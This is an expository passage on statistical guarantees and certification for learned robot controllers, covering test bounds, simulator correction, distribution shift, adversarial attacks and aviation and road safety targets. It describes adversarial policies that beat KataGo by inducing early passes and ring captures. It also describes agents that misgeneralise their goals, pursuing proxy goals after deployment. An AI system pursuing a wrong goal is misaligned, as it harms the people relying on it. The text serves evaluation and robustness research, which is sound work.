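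The formula looks like the exact binomial bound with d − 1 failures. At most d of the sampled situations determine the best design, and the others act almost like fresh tests, so the size of the controller matters again. 1,000 situations would give no useful guarantee for a network with 71,682 adjustable weights, and training such a network is not a convex problem anyway.

The scenario approach is still useful for checking a frozen network, because the engineers then have to choose only one number. They might look for the smallest limit that the drone's deviation from its path stayed within on all 1,000 test flights. With d = 1, at most 0.46% of future flights will exceed that limit, at 99% confidence. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames used this approach in 2022 to verify safety-critical systems. Vincent and colleagues class their work among methods that bound a single summary of performance, such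 as an average or a quantile. Vincent's group prefers to bound the whole distribution.

### Small numbers of hardware trials

Simulators can supply thousands of fresh environments, but trials on physical robots take time, and someone has to reset the scene after each one. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on comparing robot policies, tests of robot manipulation are often limited to 10 to 60 trials. Even if a robot succeeds in all 60, the exact upper limit on its failure rate is 7.4% at 99% confidence. If it succeeds in all of only ten trials, the limit is 37%.

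Published success rates often come without the information needed to calculate such a limit. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), by researchers at Cornell University and Toyota Research Institute, criticises the common practice of reporting a percentage with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions and the definition of success.

Vincent and colleagues used 50 trials in each of two settings to find a lower limit on a robot arm's success rate. They trained the arm by imitation to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with no other objects on the table, and then tested it with objects it had not seen in training. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50 trials, which gives a lower limit of 3.5% at 95% confidence. With objects of other colours, it succeeded in 38 of 50, which gives a lower limit of 64.1% at the same confidence. A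 user who requires a success rate of 60% could accept the robot in the setting with other colours.

Vincent and colleagues' method is slightly tighter than the Clopper–Pearson bound. Because the number of successes is always a whole number, the Clopper–Pearson bound is usually a little looser than its stated confidence requires. Vincent and colleagues remove this slack by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. No valid method without further assumptions can give limits that are closer to the true rate on average, and the gain is largest for small samples. A regulator might dislike that two manufacturers with identical test records would receive slightly different limits.

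Comparing two policies can take hundreds of trials. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, at 5% significance and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Sequential tests can need fewer trials because they check the evidence after each one and stop once it is strong enough, but the statistics must allow for these repeated checks. Vincent and colleagues warn that running trials until enough have gone well invalidates the ordinary bound. They recommend confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every stage of a test at once.

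Scoring partial progress can also reduce the number of trials needed to compare policies. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, describes a difference between policies that took 80 trials to establish with success-or-failure scores and 18 with graded ones. This helps in choosing between two prototypes, but to certify one of them, an assessor needs a limit on the rate of dangerous failures, which an average progress score does not provide.

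### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

The guarantee for Majumdar's drone covered only simulated flights. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, offer a way to use many simulated trials without assuming that the simulator is accurate. Their method, SureSim, reproduces each real test scene in the simulator, so that every real trial has a simulated partner. It then estimates the true success rate as

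average result of all simulated trials + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

The second term, called the rectifier, corrects the simulator's bias. Suppose a robot succeeds in 38 of 50 real trials and in 42 of the 50 matching simulations. The rectifier is then −8 percentage points. If the robot succeeds in 85% of several thousand further simulations, the corrected estimate is 77%.

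The gain in precision depends on how often the simulator correctly predicts the result of an individual trial. Suppose simulation and reality disagree in six of the 50 pairs, five times because only the simulated robot succeeded and once because only the real one did. The variance of the difference is then 0.114, compared with 0.182 for the real results alone. With a very large number of simulations, about 31 paired trials would be as informative as 50 real trials without a simulator. But if simulation and reality disagreed in more than about 19% of pairs, with the same overall bias, the correction would be noisier than the real results, and the engineers would be better off ignoring the simulator. A simulator with the right average success rate can therefore be useless here if it fails on different objects from the real robot.

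Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, calculates confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials, as long as the test scenes are drawn independently from the intended distribution. They tested it on two robot-arm policies, one trained for a single task and the other a large pretrained model adapted to several. SureSim needed 20–25% fewer hardware trials to reach similar bounds on performance, but in one example the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

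A reduction of a quarter is modest, given that simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers. The rectifier is estimated entirely from real trials, so extra simulations cannot reduce its uncertainty. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that such methods do not reduce the number of real trials needed when real and simulated results are almost uncorrelated. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) instead assumes a maximum difference between simulator and reality and widens the bound accordingly. This approach can use simulations alone, but someone has to justify the assumed maximum.

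### Reused tests and changing policies

A held-out bound is valid only if the test environments had no influence on the policy. Teams often break this condition by testing a policy, improving it and testing it again in the same environments. The more the team learns from each test, the less reliable the bound becomes.

If the team fixes a list of 20 policies in advance and tests them all in the same 1,000 environments, the union bound is enough. The limit for a policy with no failures rises from 0.46% to 0.76%, and the team may choose whichever policy did best. If each new version instead depends on earlier results, the bound has to cover every version that the team might have produced:

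| What the team learns after each of 20 tests | Limit for a version with no failures |
|---|---|
| Only whether the version passed | 1.8% |
| The number of failures | 12.7% |
| Full recordings of the failures | No useful limit |

If the team learns only whether the policy passed or failed each round, 20 rounds can lead to at most about a million versions. The limit is far higher if the team learns the number of failures, which can take 1,001 values per round. Both limits assume that the team learns nothing else about the test environments. An independent assessor who keeps the environments secret and reports only the verdict can therefore reuse them several times with a moderately weaker guarantee.

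Engineers will usually want to see the recordings, however, to find out why the drone crashed. Once they retrain it to avoid those crashes, the old test environments have become training data, and the new version needs a fresh test. Showing with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 459 new environments without a failure for each update, however small. Even an update that leaves the weights unchanged may need a new test. *Physical AI* points out that changing how often a controller issues commands, or how many past observations it receives, changes the system under evaluation.

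If a drone adjusts its weights after every flight, its hundredth flight depends on the previous 99, and a test of the original weights does not cover it. Memory that the policy clears between flights does not cause this problem, because every flight still starts from the same policy. For a drone that keeps learning, the engineers could freeze the learning procedure instead of the weights and treat the drone's entire first month in a warehouse as one rollout. These rollouts would be independent, but each would take a month and need a different warehouse.

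*Physical AI* notes that physical trials may also be correlated because they share an operator or a set-up, or because the robot ran continuously. Vincent and colleagues give the example of daylight fading during a series of tests. They advise engineers to write down, before the first run, how many trials they will do and how they will choose the starting conditions. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a protocol in which the policies being compared take turns, and someone who did not write the success criteria scores the runs without knowing which policy is which.

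## When deployment differs from the sample

Every bound so far assumes that the environments a policy meets in deployment come from the same distribution as the sample. A drone tested in one company's warehouses may later fly in another's, where the cylinders are thicker and the gaps narrower. The earlier bounds on its crash rate would then no longer apply. Engineers can still bound the crash rate if they know how much the two distributions differ.

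### A bound that allows for a shift

Let D be the distribution from which environments were sampled and D′ the distribution of environments in deployment. Majumdar and colleagues measure the difference with KL(D′‖D). The PAC-Bayes bound uses the same divergence, but to compare distributions over policies instead of environments.

Suppose that this divergence is at most B, and let c and c′ be the policy's failure rates on D and D′. Now sort all environments into two groups, those where the policy fails and those where it succeeds. Merging environments into groups can never increase the KL divergence between two distributions, so

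kl(c′‖c) ≤ B

where kl is the same function as in the PAC-Bayes bound. The largest c′ that satisfies this inequality is the limit on the failure rate in deployment. Engineers who know only an upper limit on c can put that limit in its place. With B = 0.01, the results are:

| Failure rate on D | Limit on D′ | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 1.4 times |
| 1% | 2.7% | 2.7 times |
| 0.1% | 0.82% | 8 times |
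| 0.01% | 0.38% | 38 times |
| One in a million | 0.157% | about 1,570 times |

The lower the guaranteed crash rate, the more a change in environment can multiply it. Suppose the drone crashes only in fields with a glass wall, which make up one field in a million in D. At the new site, one field in 636 has a glass wall, and all other fields keep their relative proportions. The KL divergence is only 0.01, because it averages over all fields and nearly all of them are about as common as before. To keep a rate of one in a million from more than doubling, B must be below about 0.0000004, whereas for a rate of 1%, a B of 0.0039 is small enough.

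More testing on D helps much less when there is a shift. If a frozen policy completes 1,000 tests with no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.46% on D and, if B is 0.01, 1.7% on D′. Completing a million tests with no failures lowers the limit on D by a factor of 1,000, but the limit on D′ only falls to 0.20%.

### An experiment with thicker cylinders

Majumdar and colleagues tried the bound on their simulated ground vehicle. All the cylinders in a field had the same radius, between 10 cm and 1.1 m. The training distribution favoured thin cylinders, while the deployment distribution made every radius equally likely, which raised the average by 11 cm. The divergence between the two was 0.0819. The limits hold with 99% confidence:

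| Fields used for training | Limit on D′ after training on D | Estimated collision rate on D′ | Limit on D′ after training on D′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 27.6% | 8.1% | 17.0% |
| 1,000 | 23.8% | 8.0% | 13.8% |
| 5,000 | 19.7% | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| 10,000 | 18.5% | 8.0% | 9.6% |

The limits after training on D are more than twice the estimated rates, and more training data cannot close the gap. Even for a policy known to crash in exactly 5.4% of training fields, a B of 0.0819 gives a limit of 16.6%. The bound must cover every distribution within that divergence, including those concentrated on fields where this policy crashes. The actual change was milder. A thousand fields from the deployment distribution gave a lower limit than 10,000 from the training distribution.

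### Other ways to measure the difference

The KL divergence belongs to a larger family, the f-divergences, and Majumdar and colleagues note that their approach works for any of them. The choice matters most when failures are rare:

| Assumption about D′ | Limit on c′ | If c is 1% | If c is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance at most 0.01 | c + 0.01 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| KL divergence at most 0.01 | largest c′ with kl(c′‖c) ≤ 0.01 | 2.7% | 0.16% |
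| Chi-squared divergence at most 0.01 | c + √(0.01 × c(1 − c)) | 2.0% | 0.010% |
| No environment more than twice as common as in D | 2c | 2.0% | 0.0002% |

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any one set of environments. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (D′(E)/D(E) − 1)² over D. Only the assumption in the last row keeps a very low rate very low, but it is the hardest to defend, because the engineers must justify it for every kind of environment, however rare. It fails if the new site contains anything that D could never produce, in which case the KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite.

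The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by measuring how far the cylinders must move, on average, to turn the fields of D into those of D′. If every cylinder at the new site stands 1 cm away from a position that D allows, the KL divergence may be infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is only 1 cm. With this distance, the limit is c + L × W, where W is the distance and L is the most that the cost can change per centimetre of movement. A collision cost has no finite L, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at contact. A smoother cost may have a finite L, but L must also include the effect of the drone's reaction to the moved cylinder over the whole flight. In an unstable control loop, where a difference of a millimetre can grow to several metres, L is too large for the limit to be useful.

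### How anyone could know B

Majumdar and colleagues could calculate B because they had defined both distributions of radii themselves, but a manufacturer has only samples. Estimating the divergence between two distributions of whole warehouses is harder than estimating a failure rate, because much of the divergence can come from environments that D almost never produces. In the example with the glass walls, 1,000 fields from the new site have a 21% chance of including no glass wall, and 1,000 fields from D would almost certainly include none.

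A manufacturer with 1,000 fields from the new site can instead fly the frozen policy in them and apply the exact binomial bound, which does not need B. Similarly, the paired real and simulated trials from the previous section directly measure how a simulator's errors affect the failure rate.

The shift-robust bound is more useful in reverse, to find how large a shift a guarantee can tolerate. Suppose an assessor requires a failure rate below 1%, and the drone's failure rate on D is bounded at 0.46%. The requirement still holds for any shift with a KL divergence up to 0.0024. In the worst case, such a shift makes the fields where the drone crashes about twice as common. Engineers who know the new site may be able to judge whether that could happen, even if they cannot calculate the divergence.

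### Detecting a harmful shift after deployment

If nobody can limit the shift in advance, an operator can try to notice it. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, use violations of a PAC-Bayes bound as the signal. They count a shift only if it raises the policy's expected cost, so new wall colours that don't affect the drone's flying should not set off an alarm. The method has four steps:

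1. Train with a form of the PAC-Bayes bound that covers one policy drawn from the posterior. This gives an upper limit U and a lower limit L on the policy's expected cost on D.
2. Run the policy in n new environments and calculate the average cost.
3. Calculate Hoeffding's margin for n environments and a confidence of 1 − δ′.
4. Declare a harmful shift if the average cost minus the margin is above U. Declare that there is none if the average cost plus the margin is at most L. Otherwise, answer "unknown".

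If U holds with probability 1 − δ, the chance of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′. A similar limit applies to the chance of wrongly declaring that there is no harmful shift.

Farid and colleagues trained a robot arm to grasp 500 simulated mugs, and reported a limit of 10% on its failure rate with 99% confidence. The square-root formula in their theorem cannot give a limit below 14% for 500 mugs, so the 10% figure presumably comes from a tighter version. They then gave the arm bowls. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, the detector flagged the shift after four attempts in simulation and three on a physical arm. A few attempts can therefore be enough when performance collapses. For example, three failures in a row put the new failure rate above 27%.

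They also trained a simulated drone to avoid cylinders, then changed the number of obstacles and the width of the gaps. Two standard detectors, which use only the neural network's outputs, reacted to changes that did not affect performance. The new method did not, and it never classified a harmful shift as harmless or the reverse. It often returned "unknown" when performance had changed only slightly.

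Small changes take much longer to detect. If U is 7% and the crash rate rises to 10%, the drone needs about 1,800 flights before an average result triggers the alarm. The problem is worse for very low rates. If a guaranteed rate of one in a million rises to 0.157%, as in the table above, the alarm would take about 650,000 flights and 1,000 crashes, because Hoeffding's margin is so wide for rare events. An exact binomial test would usually react to the first crash, after about 640 flights on average, but it could not prevent that crash. Farid and colleagues partly avoid this problem with a graded cost that rises as the drone comes within a chosen distance of an obstacle, so that near misses also count as evidence.

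The guarantee covers only a single check after a number of trials chosen in advance, so an operator who checks after every flight needs confidence sequences instead. The "unknown" answer never counts as an error, so a detector that always gave it would satisfy both error limits. If a controller is so safe that it never failed in training, L is 0, and no number of successful flights can lead the detector to declare that there is no harmful shift. The operator can only get an alarm or "unknown".

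### When an opponent chooses the environment

The shifts discussed so far were accidental. A failure rate averaged over a distribution gives even less assurance when someone searches for the situations where a policy fails.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The team kept KataGo fixed and trained an opponent to beat it. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

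The first opponent was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The team then modified KataGo to prevent such passes and trained a second opponent, using less than 14% of KataGo's training computing power. The second opponent let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games when the modified KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which is enough to play far better than any human. Against the original KataGo with ten million search steps per move, it still won 72%.

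Human amateurs can beat both opponents, so neither beat KataGo by being good at Go. KataGo's record against ordinary players was genuine, and a held-out bound calculated from those games would have been valid for further games of the same kind. Games against these opponents came from a completely different distribution. If KataGo lost one ordinary game in a billion, a loss rate of 97% would imply a KL divergence of at least 20, which is 2,000 times the value in the first table, so a shift-robust bound with any plausible B would not have covered these games.

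### Attempts to defend Go programs

A natural response is to add the discovered failures to the training data. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new opponents against each. The results depend on how much the defended program searches before each move:

| Defence | Search steps per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
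| Training on examples of the ring attack (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on more such examples (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developer produced the versions in the first two rows. The training examples protected KataGo against the original opponent, whose win rate fell to 0%. However, Tseng and colleagues brought it back to 92% by retraining that opponent with 8% of the computing power used for the defence. The 91% in the table comes from a new type of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and cannot legally recapture at the critical moment.

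In the nine-round defence, each defended version learned to win more than 95% of games against the opponent it had just trained on, using 256 search steps per move. An assessor who tested the final version on fresh games against that opponent could have obtained a low, valid upper limit on its loss rate. That limit would not have covered a new opponent, which was trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power and won 81% of its games. The defence had some value, since this opponent's win rate dropped to 4% when the program used 4,096 search steps. But the opponent from the last round still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps.

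Go favours defenders, because Go programs play far better than humans and an attacker can only make legal moves. Someone trying to crash a drone has more freedom, and can choose the position, shape and transparency of every obstacle.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) uses simpler games to show why testing with random faults is a poor substitute for testing with deliberate ones. It studies an adversary that removes some of the actions available to agents trained by self-play. In versions of Leduc poker, a small card game used in research, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training. By analogy, a drone that copes with motor faults at random moments might still crash if a fault occurs at the worst moment.

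### A competent policy with the wrong goal

After a shift, a policy may also keep its skills but use them to reach the wrong result, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin to the end of the level. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define it as a case where the policy could achieve the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour fits a different goal that also fitted the training data. The definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally.

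In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. During training, an expert in the same environment visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed this partner and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe them. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Following the wrong partner was worse than getting stuck, because an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this task, while the agent that followed the partner ended far below zero.

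Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in a maze game where an agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest requires a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its rewards.

According to Langosco and colleagues, this kind of failure requires two conditions. The training environments must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some other goal must correlate with the intended one in training but not afterwards. More variety therefore helps only if it separates the two goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that giving a controller a better model of the world can make matters worse if it plans with a systematically wrong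 estimate of the reward, because it then pursues the wrong result more effectively.

### When a bound on the true cost reveals a wrong goal

Suppose a delivery drone must land on a marked pad. In nearly all the sampled warehouses the pad is at the far end, and the drone has learned to fly there and land. Let α be the share of sampled warehouses where the pad is somewhere else. If the drone makes no other mistakes and the cost is 1 whenever it misses the pad, its true risk is α.

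An assessor who requires a failure rate below 1% will usually catch the fault if α is 5%, because a test in 1,000 fresh warehouses would produce about 50 failures and a limit of 6.8%. If α is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that the test includes no misplaced pad, in which case the limit is 0.46% and the drone passes. That limit is correct, since the true risk on D is 0.1%. But if 90% of the customer's warehouses have the pad elsewhere, the drone will miss it in 90% of them. If α is 0, no sample from D can reveal the fault, as with CoinRun. If the cost counted only collisions, the test would miss the fault for any α, because a drone that lands safely in the wrong place would have a cost of 0.

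*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this argument for training. The paper measures returns from 0 to 1 and calls an environment distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the wrong goal falls short of the best possible return for the true goal by more than C. Suppose training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, and distinguishing environments make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. If α is at most ε, that policy may pursue the wrong goal perfectly in deployment and fall short of the best true return by more than βC. With α = 0.1%, ε = 1%, β = 90% and C = 0.8, the shortfall is more than 0.72. The theorem shows that such a policy can be nearly optimal in training, but not how likely training is to find it.

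A policy can also cause the shift itself. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small world with monsters, where shields protected it but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for almost all of each one. In 200-step episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters. The agent trained on short episodes then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. A bound calculated from 25-step rollouts would have missed this problem, while one calculated from rollouts as long as the real task would have reflected it.

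### Training against wrong goals and predicting them

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training a policy on the environments where its regret is highest. Regret is the gap between the best achievable expected return in an environment and the policy's own. An adversary keeps choosing environments with high regret, and the policy learns to reduce it. If the drone ignores the pad, the adversary moves the pad until the drone stops ignoring it. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also has a regret of at most ε under any deployment distribution over the same set of environments. This result does not need B, and it covers distributions that contain only distinguishing environments.

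The proof assumes that the adversary can produce every environment that matters, that the reward is correct in all of them, and that the policy can observe the whole environment, though a weaker version covers partial observation. Low regret does not imply a low crash rate, because a drone that crashes where no policy could get through has a regret of 0. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on random environments, but they did not always find a minimal-regret policy, and some still produced policies that pursued the wrong goal. An assessor therefore cannot assume that the guarantee holds just because a regret-based method was used.

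Perhaps engineers could instead predict which goal a policy will pursue outside its sample. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then trained most of them on a second object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, often of kinds it had never seen, by placing both objects in a maze. They used the results from some pairs to score each object, and used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the other pairs. The predictions were correct for 89.7% of those pairs, so the agents' choices were fairly consistent even though nothing in training had required this.

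Goals learned in the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even when the second no longer rewarded them. If engineers pretrain a controller on one task and adapt it to another, tests on the new task alone may therefore not reveal goals left over from the old one. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences with good accuracy from its training history. But the patterns may not carry over to other systems. Brown and Young's agents generally responded more to shape than to colour, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

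## How small a failure rate must be before deployment is allowed

A bound on the crash rate helps an assessor only if it is low enough for the machine's intended use. If the drone completes 1,000 fresh test flights without a crash, the upper limit on its crash rate is 0.46% per flight. Each flight lasts five seconds, so this limit equals about 3.3 crashes per flight hour. For large aeroplanes, aviation guidance allows each kind of catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

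The case against licensing a machine on statistical evidence has four premises:

1. Deployment requires a very low failure rate.
2. After n independent trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is still about ln(1/δ)/n.
3. Nobody can run enough trials to bring this limit down to the required rate.
4. The machine and its surroundings change, so the results of earlier trials stop applying.

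If all four claims are true, testing alone cannot justify deployment. There are replies to each, but every reply depends on an assumption that the tests do not check.

### Required rates in the air and on the road

European and American guidance for large aeroplanes sorts failures by their worst effect. A catastrophic failure is one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people on board. Each such failure may occur at most 10⁻⁹ times per flight hour, a limit that comes from a rough calculation. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. If new designs are to do no worse, all their systems together may cause at most 10⁻⁷ catastrophic failures per hour. Dividing this among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures gives the limit for each.

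The table shows how many failure-free hours it would take to demonstrate each limit with 99% confidence, and how long 100 aircraft would take to fly those hours at 3,000 hours each per year. The letters are development assurance levels, which determine how rigorously engineers must develop and check a component.

| Worst effect | Usual level | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours | Time for 100 aircraft |
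|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 15,400 years |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 154 years |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 1.5 years |
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 6 days |

Aviation authorities apply the numerical limits to hardware, whose parts fail at measurable rates. For software, they instead require a disciplined development process and infer from it that dangerous errors are unlikely. Neither approach requires manufacturers to fly 4.6 billion hours.

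*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why neural networks do not fit this process well. Existing standards assume that engineers specify each behaviour and can trace it to a part of the program, but nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. Testers of ordinary software also check that their tests exercise all the code, but a single test of a neural network can reach 100% coverage because every input exercises every neuron to some degree.

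Rules for road vehicles are less strict. The European Union's 2022 technical rules for fully automated vehicles give an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Showing this with 99% confidence would take 46 million hours without a death, or about 1.15 billion miles at 25 miles per hour. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets no numerical target and requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the federal regulator collects crash reports and can order recalls.

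### Why failure-free testing runs out

Butler and Finelli (1993) made the argument for ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a program with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Running one copy until it fails would take more than a million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once until one fails would still take 114 years. They also concluded that models that extrapolate from the errors engineers find and fix during development do not remove the need for excessive testing.

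In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. Suppose that an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and treats all values as equally plausible. A system with a constant failure rate λ survives t hours with probability exp(−λt). Averaging over all values of λ gives

probability of surviving s more hours after t failure-free hours = t / (t + s)

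After a million failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of running another million without failure. Its chance of running a billion more without failure is 0.1%. Under these assumptions, a test record supports confidence about a future period roughly as long as the test, and a fleet's service life is usually far longer than any test.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the corresponding calculations for cars in *Driving to Safety*, using American figures for human drivers. All the distances are for 95% confidence:

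| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without an event, to show a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show that a vehicle is 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

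A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and 500 years to cover 11 billion.

### Crash records of driverless cars

Companies have since collected enough driverless miles to test some of these quantities. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) at the driverless-taxi company Waymo analysed its first 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. The rate of crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse was 85% below the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%).

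This is strong evidence about serious injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo reported 127 million driverless miles by September 2025. At the human rate in the table, there would be about 1.4 deaths on average over that distance, with a 25% chance of none. Even a record with no deaths would therefore not show that the cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. One could infer a fall in deaths from the fall in injuries, but only by assuming that the cars do not have rare failures that are unusually lethal.

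A good average can also hide a consistent fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Similarly, the drone crashes in every field with a very narrow gap, even though its low average crash rate over all fields is correct. The crash figures also combine many software versions, so they do not describe any one version.

### Restricting networks to less severe functions

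The simplest reply to the first premise is that not every function needs a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The drone in the running example weighs 75 grams and flew inside a net, so a crash could do little harm. A large test programme could verify a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a limit of 10⁻³ is easy to test.

In Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) initially accepts only applications whose machine-learning components contain no items at level A or B. For networks trained by unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it accepts only level D. EASA attributes these restrictions partly to its limited operating experience and partly to the lack of accepted ways to meet some of the harder objectives.

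In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has worked project by project. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, describe a Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. Collins chose a function at level D, because the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation.

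Collins described the network, its intended operating conditions, and its training data and procedure to the FAA, and provided test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an "issue paper" recording how such evidence can satisfy the existing requirements. The approval covers the method of showing compliance and does not show that the network has operated safely in service. It also applies to a network that gives advice, whereas a controller acts on its own outputs.

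This reply depends on the engineers having classified the function correctly. A recommendation is a minor hazard only if pilots keep checking it. If they come to accept every recommendation, the network is in effect choosing the altitude, and the assessor should classify it as a system that does so.

### Redundant controllers

Engineers can also meet a strict limit by combining individually less reliable components. Suppose two controllers each fail at most once in 100,000 hours, which takes 460,000 failure-free hours per controller to show. If an accident happens only when both fail in the same hour, and their failures are independent, the accident rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

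The result depends almost entirely on independence. If one failure in a hundred affects both controllers at once, the accident rate is 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. They had 27 programs written separately to one specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that establishing independence by experiment at these rates would take as long as testing the complete system directly.

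Two neural networks trained in the same simulator share a weakness, since neither has learned about anything the simulator leaves out. A conventional back-up system may fail in different ways from a neural network, but it could still depend on the same sensors.

Aviation rules sometimes allow a lower assurance level for a component when another one protects against its failure. EASA does not currently allow this reduction for items inside a machine-learning component, and says it will revisit the restriction once it has more experience.

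### Simulating rare failures

The third premise, that the number of trials is limited, is weaker in simulation. A simulator can run millions of flights, and engineers can set it to run more of the dangerous ones.

Suppose that a simulated drone crashes only when a gust exceeds five standard deviations, and that gusts follow a normal distribution. The crash probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Estimating it with a standard error of 10% by ordinary simulation takes about 350 million flights. Importance sampling draws the gusts from a different distribution, such as one centred on five standard deviations, so that half the flights end in a crash. Each crash then counts with a weight equal to the gust's real probability density divided by its density under the altered distribution. For a gust of x standard deviations, the weight is

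w(x) = exp(12.5 − 5x)

The total weight of the crashes divided by the number of flights is an unbiased estimate of the crash probability. About 570 flights now give the same precision as 350 million did before.

Engineers often do not know in advance which conditions are dangerous. Splitting methods deal with this by dividing the route to a crash into stages, for example by distance from the nearest obstacle. The simulator restarts many runs from each stage and estimates the probability of reaching the next. Nine stages with a probability of one in ten each give an overall probability of 10⁻⁹, so engineers can estimate a one-in-a-billion risk without running ordinary simulations until a crash occurs.

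In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied adaptive importance sampling to a driving system based on deep learning. The method was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary simulation. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding vehicles to behave dangerously at critical moments, and found that this was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

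These methods assume that the altered distribution reaches every important kind of failure. If the drone also crashes in gusts from the opposite side above 4.5 standard deviations, the true crash probability is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. The altered distribution practically never produces such gusts, so the estimate stays at 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 13 times too low, and its calculated error remains small.

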